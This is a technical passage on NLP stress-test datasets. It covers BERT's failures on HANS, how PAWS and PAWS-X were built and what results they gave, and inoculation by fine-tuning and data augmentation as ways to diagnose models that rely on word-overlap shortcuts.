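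In the lexical overlap set, BERT got 39% of the non-entailed pairs with "and" right, but none of the pairs that only swap the subject and object, which are the shortest and plainest in the set. Even the 39% overstates how well BERT handled "and", because it scored only 77% on entailed pairs with the same kind of premise, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors". It therefore answered "non-entailment" for 23% of the entailed pairs and 39% of the non-entailed ones.

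The passive sentence "The senators were helped by the managers" entails that the managers helped the senators, but not that the senators helped the managers. BERT scored 100% on the first kind of hypothesis and 0% on the second, so it predicted entailment regardless of the order of the nouns.

BERT did better on constituents (16%) than on subsequences (4%), even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the templates they chose for subsequences may be harder, or that a model may follow a broad rule while making exceptions for particular words. The scores point to exceptions of some kind, since BERT got half of its answers right for clauses inside "unless" or "if" and almost none right for clauses joined by "or".

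These figures come from one training run of BERT. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found scores between 5% and 55% across repeated runs on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning averaged 9.5% on the same pairs.

### Whether the sentences are too hard

Some HANS sentences are difficult for people. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" can lead readers to take "the doctors" as the object of "presented", and the mistake only becomes clear at the last word. Psychologists have studied such sentences for decades. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

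To measure how hard HANS is for people, McCoy and colleagues divided it into 114 categories by template and key word, and collected five judgements from crowd workers on each of 20 pairs per category. The workers averaged 76% accuracy. Nangia and Bowman had measured 92% on MNLI for workers from the same platform, so HANS is clearly harder. Three linguists who had not heard of the project each labelled one pair per category and ten simple control pairs, and averaged 97%. That figure is rough because it comes from only three people, but it suggests that careful readers agree with the labels.

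The difficulty of the pairs alone can't explain the models' scores. The workers did about equally well on the entailed pairs (75%) and the non-entailed pairs (77%), while BERT averaged 97% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the non-entailed ones.

McCoy and colleagues kept 95 of the 200 workers and excluded the rest for making at least one mistake on ten control pairs. Five of these pairs repeated the premise word for word, and five negated it ("The doctor did not see the lawyer"). A worker who judged purely by overlap would have passed, because an identical sentence overlaps completely and a negated one contains new words. This check removed careless workers, who spent about four seconds on each pair compared with nine for the others. There is no reason to think that the exclusions weakened the comparison by removing people who followed the shortcut.

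### Missing grammar, or grammar left unused

McCoy and colleagues reject another possibility, that BERT can't tell a subject from an object and so has to fall back on the words themselves. They cite Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019), which tested the same version of BERT before any fine-tuning. Goldberg hid the verb in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT scored "is" or "are" higher. To choose correctly, a model has to find the subject, even when another noun is closer to the verb. BERT was right for 97% of natural sentences with one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. It was right for 83% of sentences in which random words of the same type replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that meaning gave little help.

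However, the BERT that failed on HANS had since been fine-tuned on MNLI and might have lost the ability. McCoy and colleagues thought this unlikely because MNLI is small compared with BERT's original training text. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* by training small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information from BERT's internal states. On the relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, the probes scored 95.5 out of 100 before fine-tuning on MNLI and 94.9 after. On who did what to whom, they scored 92.9 before and 92.5 after.

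The information is therefore still somewhere in the network, but perhaps not where it is needed. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) examined BERT layer by layer and found that fine-tuning on MNLI reduces linguistic knowledge in the higher layers, starting between layers five and seven of twelve. Merchant and colleagues also found the largest losses in the top layers, though they considered them small. BERT's NLI answer comes from the final layer, so knowledge that remains only in lower layers might have little influence on it.

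Goldberg's result may also overstate how well BERT handled grammar to begin with. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, repeated the agreement test on nonsense sentences built from templates. BERT did well on simple ones but failed when they contained a single misleading noun. Every HANS noun suits every verb, so meaning helps BERT as little in HANS as in nonsense sentences. A weakness in grammar could therefore explain some of the errors on sentences like "The managers near the scientist shouted". It is a poor explanation for BERT's 0% score on the subject-object swaps, which have no extra noun to mislead the model.

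Min and colleagues call the two accounts the "missed connection" hypothesis, in which BERT has the relevant grammar but training on MNLI did not teach it that inference depends on that grammar, and the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, in which BERT lacks the grammar. Each can be true of different constructions. In their retraining experiment, a few hundred swapped sentences helped with most constructions but hardly at all with passives, which suggests that BERT already had the grammar for most constructions but lacked it for passives.

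### Overlap, or unfamiliar constructions

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They point out that overlap is a legitimate part of the evidence for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher", a word the premise lacks, makes the pair neutral. Even an ideal model has to notice that change. The error is treating overlap as sufficient. To test for it, a researcher has to keep the overlap and change the label in some other way, such as with a passive or the word "probably". A model may then fail because it doesn't understand the passive, so its failure doesn't necessarily show that it relies on overlap.

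Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. On the non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% in HANS but 82.5% in MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same family, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. They concluded that part of a model's poor performance on a challenge set may come from constructions that are rare in the training data. McCoy and colleagues' control doesn't rule this out, because it covers the verbs but not every construction in the templates.

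The comparison has its own weakness, because a threshold of 80% allows up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words to be new, and a single new word such as "not" or "never" may give the label away. The 82.5% could therefore come from one shortcut overriding another. Rare constructions also can't explain the errors on subject-object swaps, which use very common sentence structures.

The two explanations fit together if a model falls back on overlap when it recognises nothing better. Bhargava and colleagues found some evidence for this. They introduced random typing errors into 30% of the content words in MNLI pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on the entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on the contradictions, so the errors pushed both models towards "entailment". This is surprising because typing errors reduce overlap. One explanation they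 suggest is that the errors hid the subtler clues to non-entailment but left enough matching words to favour the default answer.

### Larger models

Bhargava and colleagues also fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI and averaged their accuracy over the two halves of HANS. Four versions of BERT smaller than the base model scored 50% to 51%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. BERT-base scored 54%, BERT-large 72% and RoBERTa-large 80%. ALBERT-base reached 67% with a tenth of BERT-base's parameters, so size wasn't the only factor. The training software also affected accuracy, with BERT-base averaging 69% when the team used its own code instead of a standard library.

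Much larger models can show the same imbalance after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each more than 60 times the size of BERT-base, on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI with two labels. On HANS, Llama scored 99.9% on the entailed pairs and 39.2% on the non-entailed pairs, while Qwen scored 99.2% and 45.1%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning or worked examples, and it scored 82% on HANS overall.

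## PAWS: paraphrase pairs with the same words in a different order

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether paraphrase identification models rely on word overlap. It uses real sentences from Quora and Wikipedia rather than templates. Zhang and colleagues built it because only about 200 of the 400,000 QQP pairs contain the same words but are not paraphrases, which is too few to teach a model that word order matters.

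PAWS has 108,463 pairs in three parts. PAWS-QQP (12,665 pairs) starts from Quora questions and PAWS-Wiki (65,401 pairs) from Wikipedia sentences. The other 30,397 pairs, also from Wikipedia, serve only as extra training data.

### Swapping words under a language model

The first method rearranges the words of a single sentence. Given "Flights from New York to Florida", the program works as follows:

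1. A tagger marks the part of speech of each word, and a second tool looks for names of people, places and organisations. If the second tool gives a name a probability above 95%, its tag replaces the part of speech, so "New York" and "Florida" both become locations. The sequence of tags is now a template.
2. The program groups the words by tag. "New York" and "Florida" are the candidates for both location slots.
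3. It fills the slots from left to right, using each word once. A language model trained on a billion words scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the 100 best at each step. This procedure is called beam search.
4. It takes the best complete sentence other than the original, here "Flights from Florida to New York".

This example has only two possible arrangements, but a sentence with four nouns and three adjectives already has 4! × 3! = 144.

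The program keeps the new sentence *s′* only if it is almost as probable as the original *s*:

LM(*s′*) ≥ LM(*s*) − 3.0

LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence. If these are natural logarithms, the new sentence can be at most about 20 times less probable than the original. About 3% of the source sentences gave a usable result. Zhang and colleagues also removed 99% of the pairs that merely reorder a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

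Most swaps change the meaning. Human raters judged 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs not to be paraphrases. A test set made only of such pairs would reward a model for always answering "not a paraphrase", so PAWS also needed paraphrases with high overlap. Swapping can produce only some kinds of these, because it leaves the sequence of tags unchanged. It can't, for example, move "in 1953" from the end of a sentence to the beginning.

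### Back translation through German

The second method translates a Wikipedia sentence into German and back into English. One system produces five German translations and another produces five English versions of each, for up to 25 versions of the original. Zhang and colleagues chose German because it led to more reordering than other languages. They didn't use the method on Quora questions, which the systems translated poorly.

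They then filtered the results by word similarity, defined as the cosine between the two sentences' word counts. If **a** and **b** list how often each word occurs in the two sentences, the similarity is

**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

and it has to be at least 0.9. In one pair, "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians" becomes "Erikson founded the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians". Nine of the ten words match, so the similarity is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9, right at the limit.

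A second measure, the inversion rate, shows how much the word order changes. The program matches each word with its counterpart in the other sentence, then calculates the fraction of pairs of matched words that appear in the opposite order. Six matched words form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so if 9 of them are reversed, the inversion rate is 9/15 = 0.6. The two flight sentences also have six matched words, but only five reversed pairs, so their rate is 0.33.

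At least half of the selected pairs needed an inversion rate above 0.02. Swapping two neighbouring words in a ten-word sentence is enough, since it gives a rate of 1/45, or 0.022. The rest could keep the original order and differ only in a replaced word, as the Erikson pair does.

### Five raters, and a rule for recombined pairs

Word swapping and back translation can each produce both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Swapping the names in "Tom met Jerry", for example, barely changes the meaning. If Zhang and colleagues had labelled every swapped pair as a non-paraphrase, they would have mislabelled 33% of the Quora pairs and 12% of the Wikipedia pairs. Labelling every back-translated pair as a paraphrase would have been wrong 5% of the time.

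Annotators first read each swapped sentence without seeing the original, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. Five people then judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase. On average, 92.0% of the individual answers for Quora pairs matched the majority answer, compared with 94.7% for swapped Wikipedia pairs and 94.8% for back translations. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because at least three of the five answers always match the majority.

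The researchers kept a swapped pair only if at least four of the five raters agreed on its label. This removed 12% of the Quora pairs and 8% of the Wikipedia pairs, and raised agreement to 95.8% and 97.5%. In one dropped pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second was the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters said these were not paraphrases and two said they were. The filter makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases that a model would encounter in practice.

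To balance the labels in PAWS-Wiki, Zhang and colleagues also paired swapped sentences with back translations of the same original. They derived the label of each new pair from the two existing ones:

- If the swapped sentence and the back translation are both paraphrases of the original, they are paraphrases of each other.
- If exactly one of them is a paraphrase of the original, they are not paraphrases of each other.
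- If neither is, the label is unknown and the pair is left out.

Suppose the original is "Flights from New York to Florida", the swapped version is "Flights from Florida to New York" and the back translation is "Flights to Florida from New York". The back translation means the same as the original and the swapped version doesn't, so the back translation and the swapped version form a new non-paraphrase pair.

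If the translation had wrongly produced "Flights to New York from Florida", neither version would match the original, but they would match each other. A different mistake, such as "Flights from New York over Florida", would match neither sentence. The two labels would be the same in both cases, so the rule leaves such pairs out.

At least 25,000 pairs in PAWS-Wiki must have derived labels, because raters judged too few pairs directly to account for the total. The rule for deriving labels assumes that paraphrases have exactly the same meaning. Two differences that raters consider too small to matter could add up to one that matters, although the strict filter on rater agreement makes this less likely.

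The recombined pairs also make replaced words a less reliable cue. Without them, a pair with a replaced word would usually come from back translation and therefore be a paraphrase, so a model could learn to look for replaced words instead of comparing what the sentences mean.

### Scores before and after training on PAWS

Zhang and colleagues tested six models. Some represent each word in the context of the whole sentence, and some compare individual words across the two sentences. Only BERT and DIIN, a small network for sentence pairs, do both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

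| Model | Whole-sentence context | Compares words across sentences | QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, PAWS pairs added | PAWS-Wiki, trained on PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | No | No | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | Yes | No | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | Yes | No | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| Decomposable Attention | No | Yes | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
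| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | Yes | Yes | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

About 31% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would get about that score. BERT's 33.5% is hardly different, particularly since the evaluation set has only 677 pairs. Overall accuracy doesn't show how each model did on paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately. If BERT recognised all the paraphrases, it must have been right on only about 3% of the other pairs.

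Adding the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to the QQP training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP to 85.0% and left its QQP accuracy at 90.5%, so BERT had previously lacked suitable training examples. The bag-of-words model gained one point because it cannot represent word order.

With PAWS training, ESIM gained 28 points in accuracy and Decomposable Attention gained 34, but both still scored below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) is a better guide, as it measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs. A random ranking would score about 31% on PAWS-QQP. Training on PAWS raised the AUC of ESIM from 26.9% to 48.1%, Decomposable Attention from 26.3% to 51.1% and BERT from 35.1% to 83.1%.

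Even the 51.1% is suspicious, because Decomposable Attention ignores word order. It probably learned which words tend to occur in each kind of pair, or used traces of the annotators' corrections, which changed a quarter of the Quora sentences. This suggests that PAWS-QQP contains some shortcuts too.

PAWS-Wiki allows a cleaner test of model design. Decomposable Attention scored 57.1% there, barely above the 56% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". When Zhang and colleagues gave it word representations from a BiLSTM, which depend on the surrounding sentence, and trained it on the same data, it scored 68.6%.

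PAWS also includes 656,000 extra training pairs labeled automatically, on the assumption that every swap changes the meaning and every back translation preserves it. When the models were trained on these pairs first, the improved model's score rose from 68.6% to 88.8%, but the original model's fell slightly, to 55.8%. Model size mattered much less than design. DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million, but DIIN came within two points of BERT on both sets.

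### How much training data, and from where

The AUC of both DIIN and BERT on PAWS-QQP rose gradually from about 30% to 74% with 6,000 PAWS training pairs, and was still rising when all the pairs had been used. A few hundred training examples would not have been enough to judge either model.

Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN on different combinations of the data to test whether what it learned carries over to other text. The table gives its AUC in per cent. A random ranking would score about 31% on PAWS-QQP and 44% on PAWS-Wiki.

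| Training data | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and extra swapped pairs | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP and both PAWS sets | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| All of these | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Training on Quora pairs helped with Wikipedia pairs and vice versa, so part of what the model learned is general. But 49,401 Wikipedia training pairs helped less on Quora than 11,988 Quora pairs. Subject matter is only part of the reason, because adding the extra swapped pairs, which also come from Wikipedia, raised the Quora score from 58.5% to 70.6%. PAWS-QQP consists entirely of swapped pairs, so the model seems to have learned partly from how the pairs were made.

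DIIN's AUC on ordinary QQP stayed between 95.1% and 95.3% across all the training combinations. They all included the QQP training data, so these results don't show how a model trained on PAWS alone would perform on QQP.

In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on PAWS-Wiki alone and tested it on ten datasets. It misclassified 15.2% of pairs from PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, but it classified many unrelated or loosely related sentences as paraphrases. Its error rate was 32% on SNLI pairs labelled neutral or contradiction, and 47% on pairs that people had rated no higher than 3 out of 5 for similarity.

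PAWS contains almost no easy non-paraphrases, which might explain these errors. Michail and colleagues therefore replaced one sentence with a random one in some of the non-paraphrase training pairs. Doing this to 25% of them lowered the average error across the benchmark only from 27.5% to 26.3%, so a lack of easy examples can't be the whole explanation. Doing it to 75% raised the error to 36.8%, possibly because random sentences are so easy to reject that a model trained mostly on them learns to accept anything on the same topic.

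Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, found a similar drawback with embedding models, which are sentence encoders used to measure similarity. After training on PAWS, three such models did well on PAWS-X, but their scores on QQP pairs with matched overlap fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

PAWS also leaves out paraphrases that share few words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out this gap in adversarial paraphrase sets generally. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a Marathi dataset, includes both paraphrases and non-paraphrases in each of five bands of word overlap.

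### PAWS-X: the same pairs in six other languages

For *PAWS-X* (2019), Yang, Zhang and colleagues hired professionals to translate about 4,000 PAWS-Wiki pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This was simpler than repeating the original method, which needs a good tagger and name recogniser for each language. The 23,659 translated pairs are for development and testing, and they keep the labels of the English originals. A machine translation system translated the training pairs.

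The translators saw each sentence separately, so they sometimes translated the same name in two ways. In one Chinese pair, "Four Rivers" and "Audubon" appear in English in the first sentence but in Chinese in the second. Such pairs test whether a model recognises names as well as whether it attends to word order.

Yang and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT either on the English pairs alone or on all seven languages together. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 55%.

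| Training data | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 93.5 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| All seven languages | 93.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Much of what BERT learned from English carried over to the other languages, especially the European ones. Worse machine translation for the Asian languages and their greater grammatical differences from English may both contribute to the gap. A bag-of-words model trained on translated pairs averaged only 52.7% over the six languages, so the translated sets still can't be solved by matching words.

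The model trained on all languages labelled 61.7% of the test items correctly in every language and 1.6% (32 items) incorrectly in every language. Yang and colleagues found that most of those 32 were hard or very ambiguous, and that some had a wrong label or a badly generated sentence.

### Newer models, and whether they trained on PAWS

Large language models that answer from a prompt don't need PAWS training data, but their error rates vary with the wording of the prompt. Michail and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on all seven languages of PAWS-X. Its error rate was 44.7% when the prompt asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", 40.7% for "semantically equivalent" and 38.1% for "expressing the same content". Adding four worked examples from PAWS-Wiki to the prompt lowered each error rate by 5 to 7 percentage points.

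With the first prompt, the model labeled 79% of the PAWS-Wiki training pairs as paraphrases, but only 44% are. It may have relied on shared words or used a looser definition of "paraphrase" than the PAWS raters did. The effect of the prompt's wording suggests that the looser definition accounts for at least part of the problem.

Deng tested several models on English PAWS-X pairs, chosen so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly equal word overlap. The score is the probability that a model rates a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.92 and 0.99 without worked examples, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored about 0.61.

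The models' internal states contained information that their weaker answers didn't reflect. Deng trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state after it had processed both sentences, and it scored 0.90 for Llama 3 and 0.92 for Mistral. When the models processed each sentence separately, a classifier given both internal states scored close to 0.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that models do best on PAWS when they can compare the two sentences directly.

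A high score means less if a model has already trained on PAWS, and some instruction-tuned models probably have. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many datasets rewritten as requests and answers. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes the first FLAN model, for which researchers rewrote 62 datasets. Before testing on one type of task, they removed all datasets of that type from the training data, so a test on paraphrases would have been fair.

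That precaution doesn't protect someone who later tests a model trained on the full mixture. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes the larger mixture of 1,836 tasks used to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists PAWS-Wiki among its datasets from the FLAN collection, so Flan-T5 very probably trained on PAWS.

Deng's results fit this. The same kind of classifier scored 0.95 on the internal states of Flan-T5-base, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on those of T5-small and BART-base, two models without FLAN training. T5-small is smaller than Flan-T5-base, and instruction tuning may help in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PAWS.

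Embedding models trained on public data collections may also have been trained on PAWS-X. For *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) drew much of their training data from two such collections, KaLM and Nemotron, and had to remove PAWS-X, Quora and other data to keep their tests fair.

If a model has trained on PAWS, its score should be compared with BERT's 85% after training on PAWS rather than its 33.5% before. A high score then shows that the model can learn the distinction from examples, but not that it would have attended to word order without them. Qwen2.5's scores are harder to interpret because its developers have not published its full training data. Deng also replaced the content words with invented ones, and Qwen's internal states still distinguished paraphrases from other pairs much better when it processed both sentences together than separately. This makes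 it unlikely that the model had just memorized the sentences, but it could still have learned the task from PAWS.

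## Training on a few stress-test examples to find the cause of a failure

A model can fail a stress test because its training data contained too few examples of the relevant kind, or because it can't learn the distinction from any reasonable number of examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed telling these causes apart by training the failing model on a small number of stress-test examples and checking whether it recovers. The name compares these examples to a vaccine.

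### The procedure and its three outcomes

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset, here MNLI, and measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the stress test. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on up to 1,000 stress-test examples that are not part of the test.
3. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the new examples. Using the original set for this decision keeps further stress-test examples out of the process, and checks that the model doesn't forget MNLI entirely.
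4. Measure both accuracies again.

Liu and colleagues applied it to ESIM and Decomposable Attention, using five of the six NLI Stress Tests:

| Stress-test accuracy | MNLI accuracy | Suggested cause | Sets with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the MNLI level | Stays the same | A gap in the training data | Word overlap, negation |
| Hardly changes | Stays the same | A weakness of the model | Spelling, length mismatch |
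| May or may not rise | Falls | A conflict between the two datasets, for example in their labels or cues | Numbers |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, to recover over 90% of the difference between its accuracy on MNLI and its accuracy on both the word overlap set and the negation set. Liu and colleagues concluded that models fail on these two sets because of gaps in the training data that are easy to fill. However, each set adds the same tautology to every hypothesis, so a model can recover by learning to ignore one fixed phrase. Its recovery therefore shows little about how it handles overlap or negation elsewhere.

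Neither model closed much of the gap on spelling or length mismatch, though ESIM's length mismatch gap was only 2.5 points to begin with. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that receives information about the letters in each word. It also closed little of the spelling gap, which suggests that the problem goes beyond how the model represents single words.

They call this a fundamental weakness of the model, but 1,000 examples are too few to establish that. Typing errors differ from one example to the next, so a small sample covers only a few of them, whereas a single example shows a fixed tautology in full. On PAWS, BERT and DIIN were still improving after thousands of training pairs. However, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa handled misspellings fairly well without special training, which fits the idea that the earlier models were at fault.

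### Three rules that solve most of the numerical set

On the numerical set, ESIM closed the entire gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI. It is hard to believe that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation by sorting the 7,596 pairs according to where "more than" or "less than" appears, as they describe it:

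| Rule | Pairs it applies to | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence has the phrase, answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis has it, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise has it, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 (82%) |

None of these rules uses a number. Closing the gap is even easier than following all three, because ESIM only has to match its accuracy of about 77% on MNLI.

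The second and third rules seem to swap the premise and hypothesis. In the construction Naik and colleagues describe, the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails the hypothesis that he has less than 750. The phrase "less than" is in the hypothesis, so the second rule would wrongly label this pair neutral. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* itself prints the pair in this order.

The counts fit the construction well if "premise" and "hypothesis" are swapped in the rules. All 2,532 neutral pairs then have the phrase in the premise, as they must, because they are entailed pairs in reverse order. The contradictions split almost evenly between the two ways of making them, with 1,235 that only change a number and 1,231 that add a phrase before the original number. The other 66 contradictions and 66 entailments probably come from 66 source sentences that already contained one of the phrases.

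The mistake could be in the description of the rules or in the order of the sentences in the data file. A copy of the set on Hugging Face calls the columns "sentence1" and "sentence2", which doesn't show which one is the premise. The 82% holds either way, because the rules depend only on which column has the phrase. Reversed columns would matter more for the models' scores, since a model that took the first column as the premise would have correct answers marked wrong on most of the entailed and neutral pairs.

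The way the pairs were built allows an even better set of rules. Among the 3,697 pairs in the last group, the phrase comes before a changed number in the entailments and before the original number in the contradictions. Checking whether the number has changed should therefore classify almost all of them correctly and bring the total to about 98%, still without comparing the sizes of two numbers.

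Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) left the set out of their benchmark in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, partly because its neutral pairs are just entailment pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped. They also objected that many premises contain several numbers and the program changes only one, which often makes the hypothesis ambiguous. Their own comparison pairs include swapped entailments too, but they reuse the resulting premises with other hypotheses and put "not" before some of the phrases. These changes should make the position of "more than" a weaker clue to the label.

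### A second tautology and withheld templates

If retraining has fixed a general weakness, the model should also do well on examples that test that weakness in a different form. Naik and colleagues tested this with a BiLSTM, their simple recurrent encoder. Before retraining, it scored 57.0% on the word overlap set and 51.4% on the negation set. After retraining on examples with one tautology, it scored 68.9% on that tautology but only 49.0% on another. It had apparently learned to disregard the phrase it was retrained on but still had trouble with other irrelevant statements.

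Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Diversify Your Datasets* that, after inoculation, a model may improve on one challenge set and still fail on another that targets the same phenomenon but uses, for example, more complex grammar. They therefore control such properties separately to find out whether a model has learned the phenomenon or only the dataset.

In a larger experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs, made from the same templates as the HANS test set, to the MNLI training data and retrained all four of their models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, many of which can't be solved without word order. Its MNLI accuracy also fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, and SPINN's fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. BERT and ESIM each gained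 0.3 points on MNLI.

These scores could come from memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on some of the left-out templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Other HANS templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
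| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| The judge that thanked the lawyer called the author | The lawyer called the author | Non-entailment | 1 | 93 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | Non-entailment | 39 | 8 |
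| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors | The banker ran | Entailment | 100 | 3 |

BERT learned something beyond the specific templates it was trained on. Its average accuracy on the 15 non-entailed templates rose from 12% to 56%, even though its training data didn't include the template being tested. But its accuracy on the entailed templates fell from 97% to 73%, so part of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

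The results on passives show how specific BERT's learning could be. It scored 0% on entailed passives when the only passives in its training data were non-entailed, and 0% on non-entailed passives when the only ones in training were entailed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that, in the first case, BERT learned to treat every pair with a passive premise as non-entailed. If so, training meant to remove one shortcut created another. Something similar may have happened with "and", since accuracy on the non-entailed pairs with "and" dropped from 39% to 8% when training included only the entailed ones.

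BERT also transferred some of what it had learned to a set that Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018 from comparatives, a construction absent from HANS. In a typical non-entailed pair, the premise is that a cat is not more nasty than a dog, and the hypothesis is that the dog is not more nasty than the cat. After training on all the HANS templates, BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so a general preference for "non-entailment" can't explain the gain here. McCoy and colleagues think the short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

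### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and took them from MNLI, so that the new training sentences would differ from HANS in vocabulary and style. They were testing their two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. If BERT already has the grammar, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several others; otherwise, it should need many examples and learn each construction separately.

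Their program looks for MNLI sentences with a subject and a direct object, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". In the version that worked best, it replaces the original premise with the hypothesis, then makes a new hypothesis by swapping the subject and object, here "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". It labels every such pair neutral. Some of these labels are wrong, for example with the verb "met", because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too.

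Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the MNLI training data. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives average percentage accuracy on HANS over 15 training runs for each number of added pairs and 100 runs without added pairs.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, non-entailed | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Overlap, entailed | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
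| Subsequence, non-entailed | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent, entailed | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

Adding about 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the training set, produced nearly all of the improvement on lexical overlap. Accuracy on HANS's own subject-object swaps rose from 19% to 53% with 101 pairs and to 100% with 405. Accuracy also rose on two constructions that the added pairs were not meant to teach. With the largest set, it went from 33% to 83% on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses, and from 41% to 89% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

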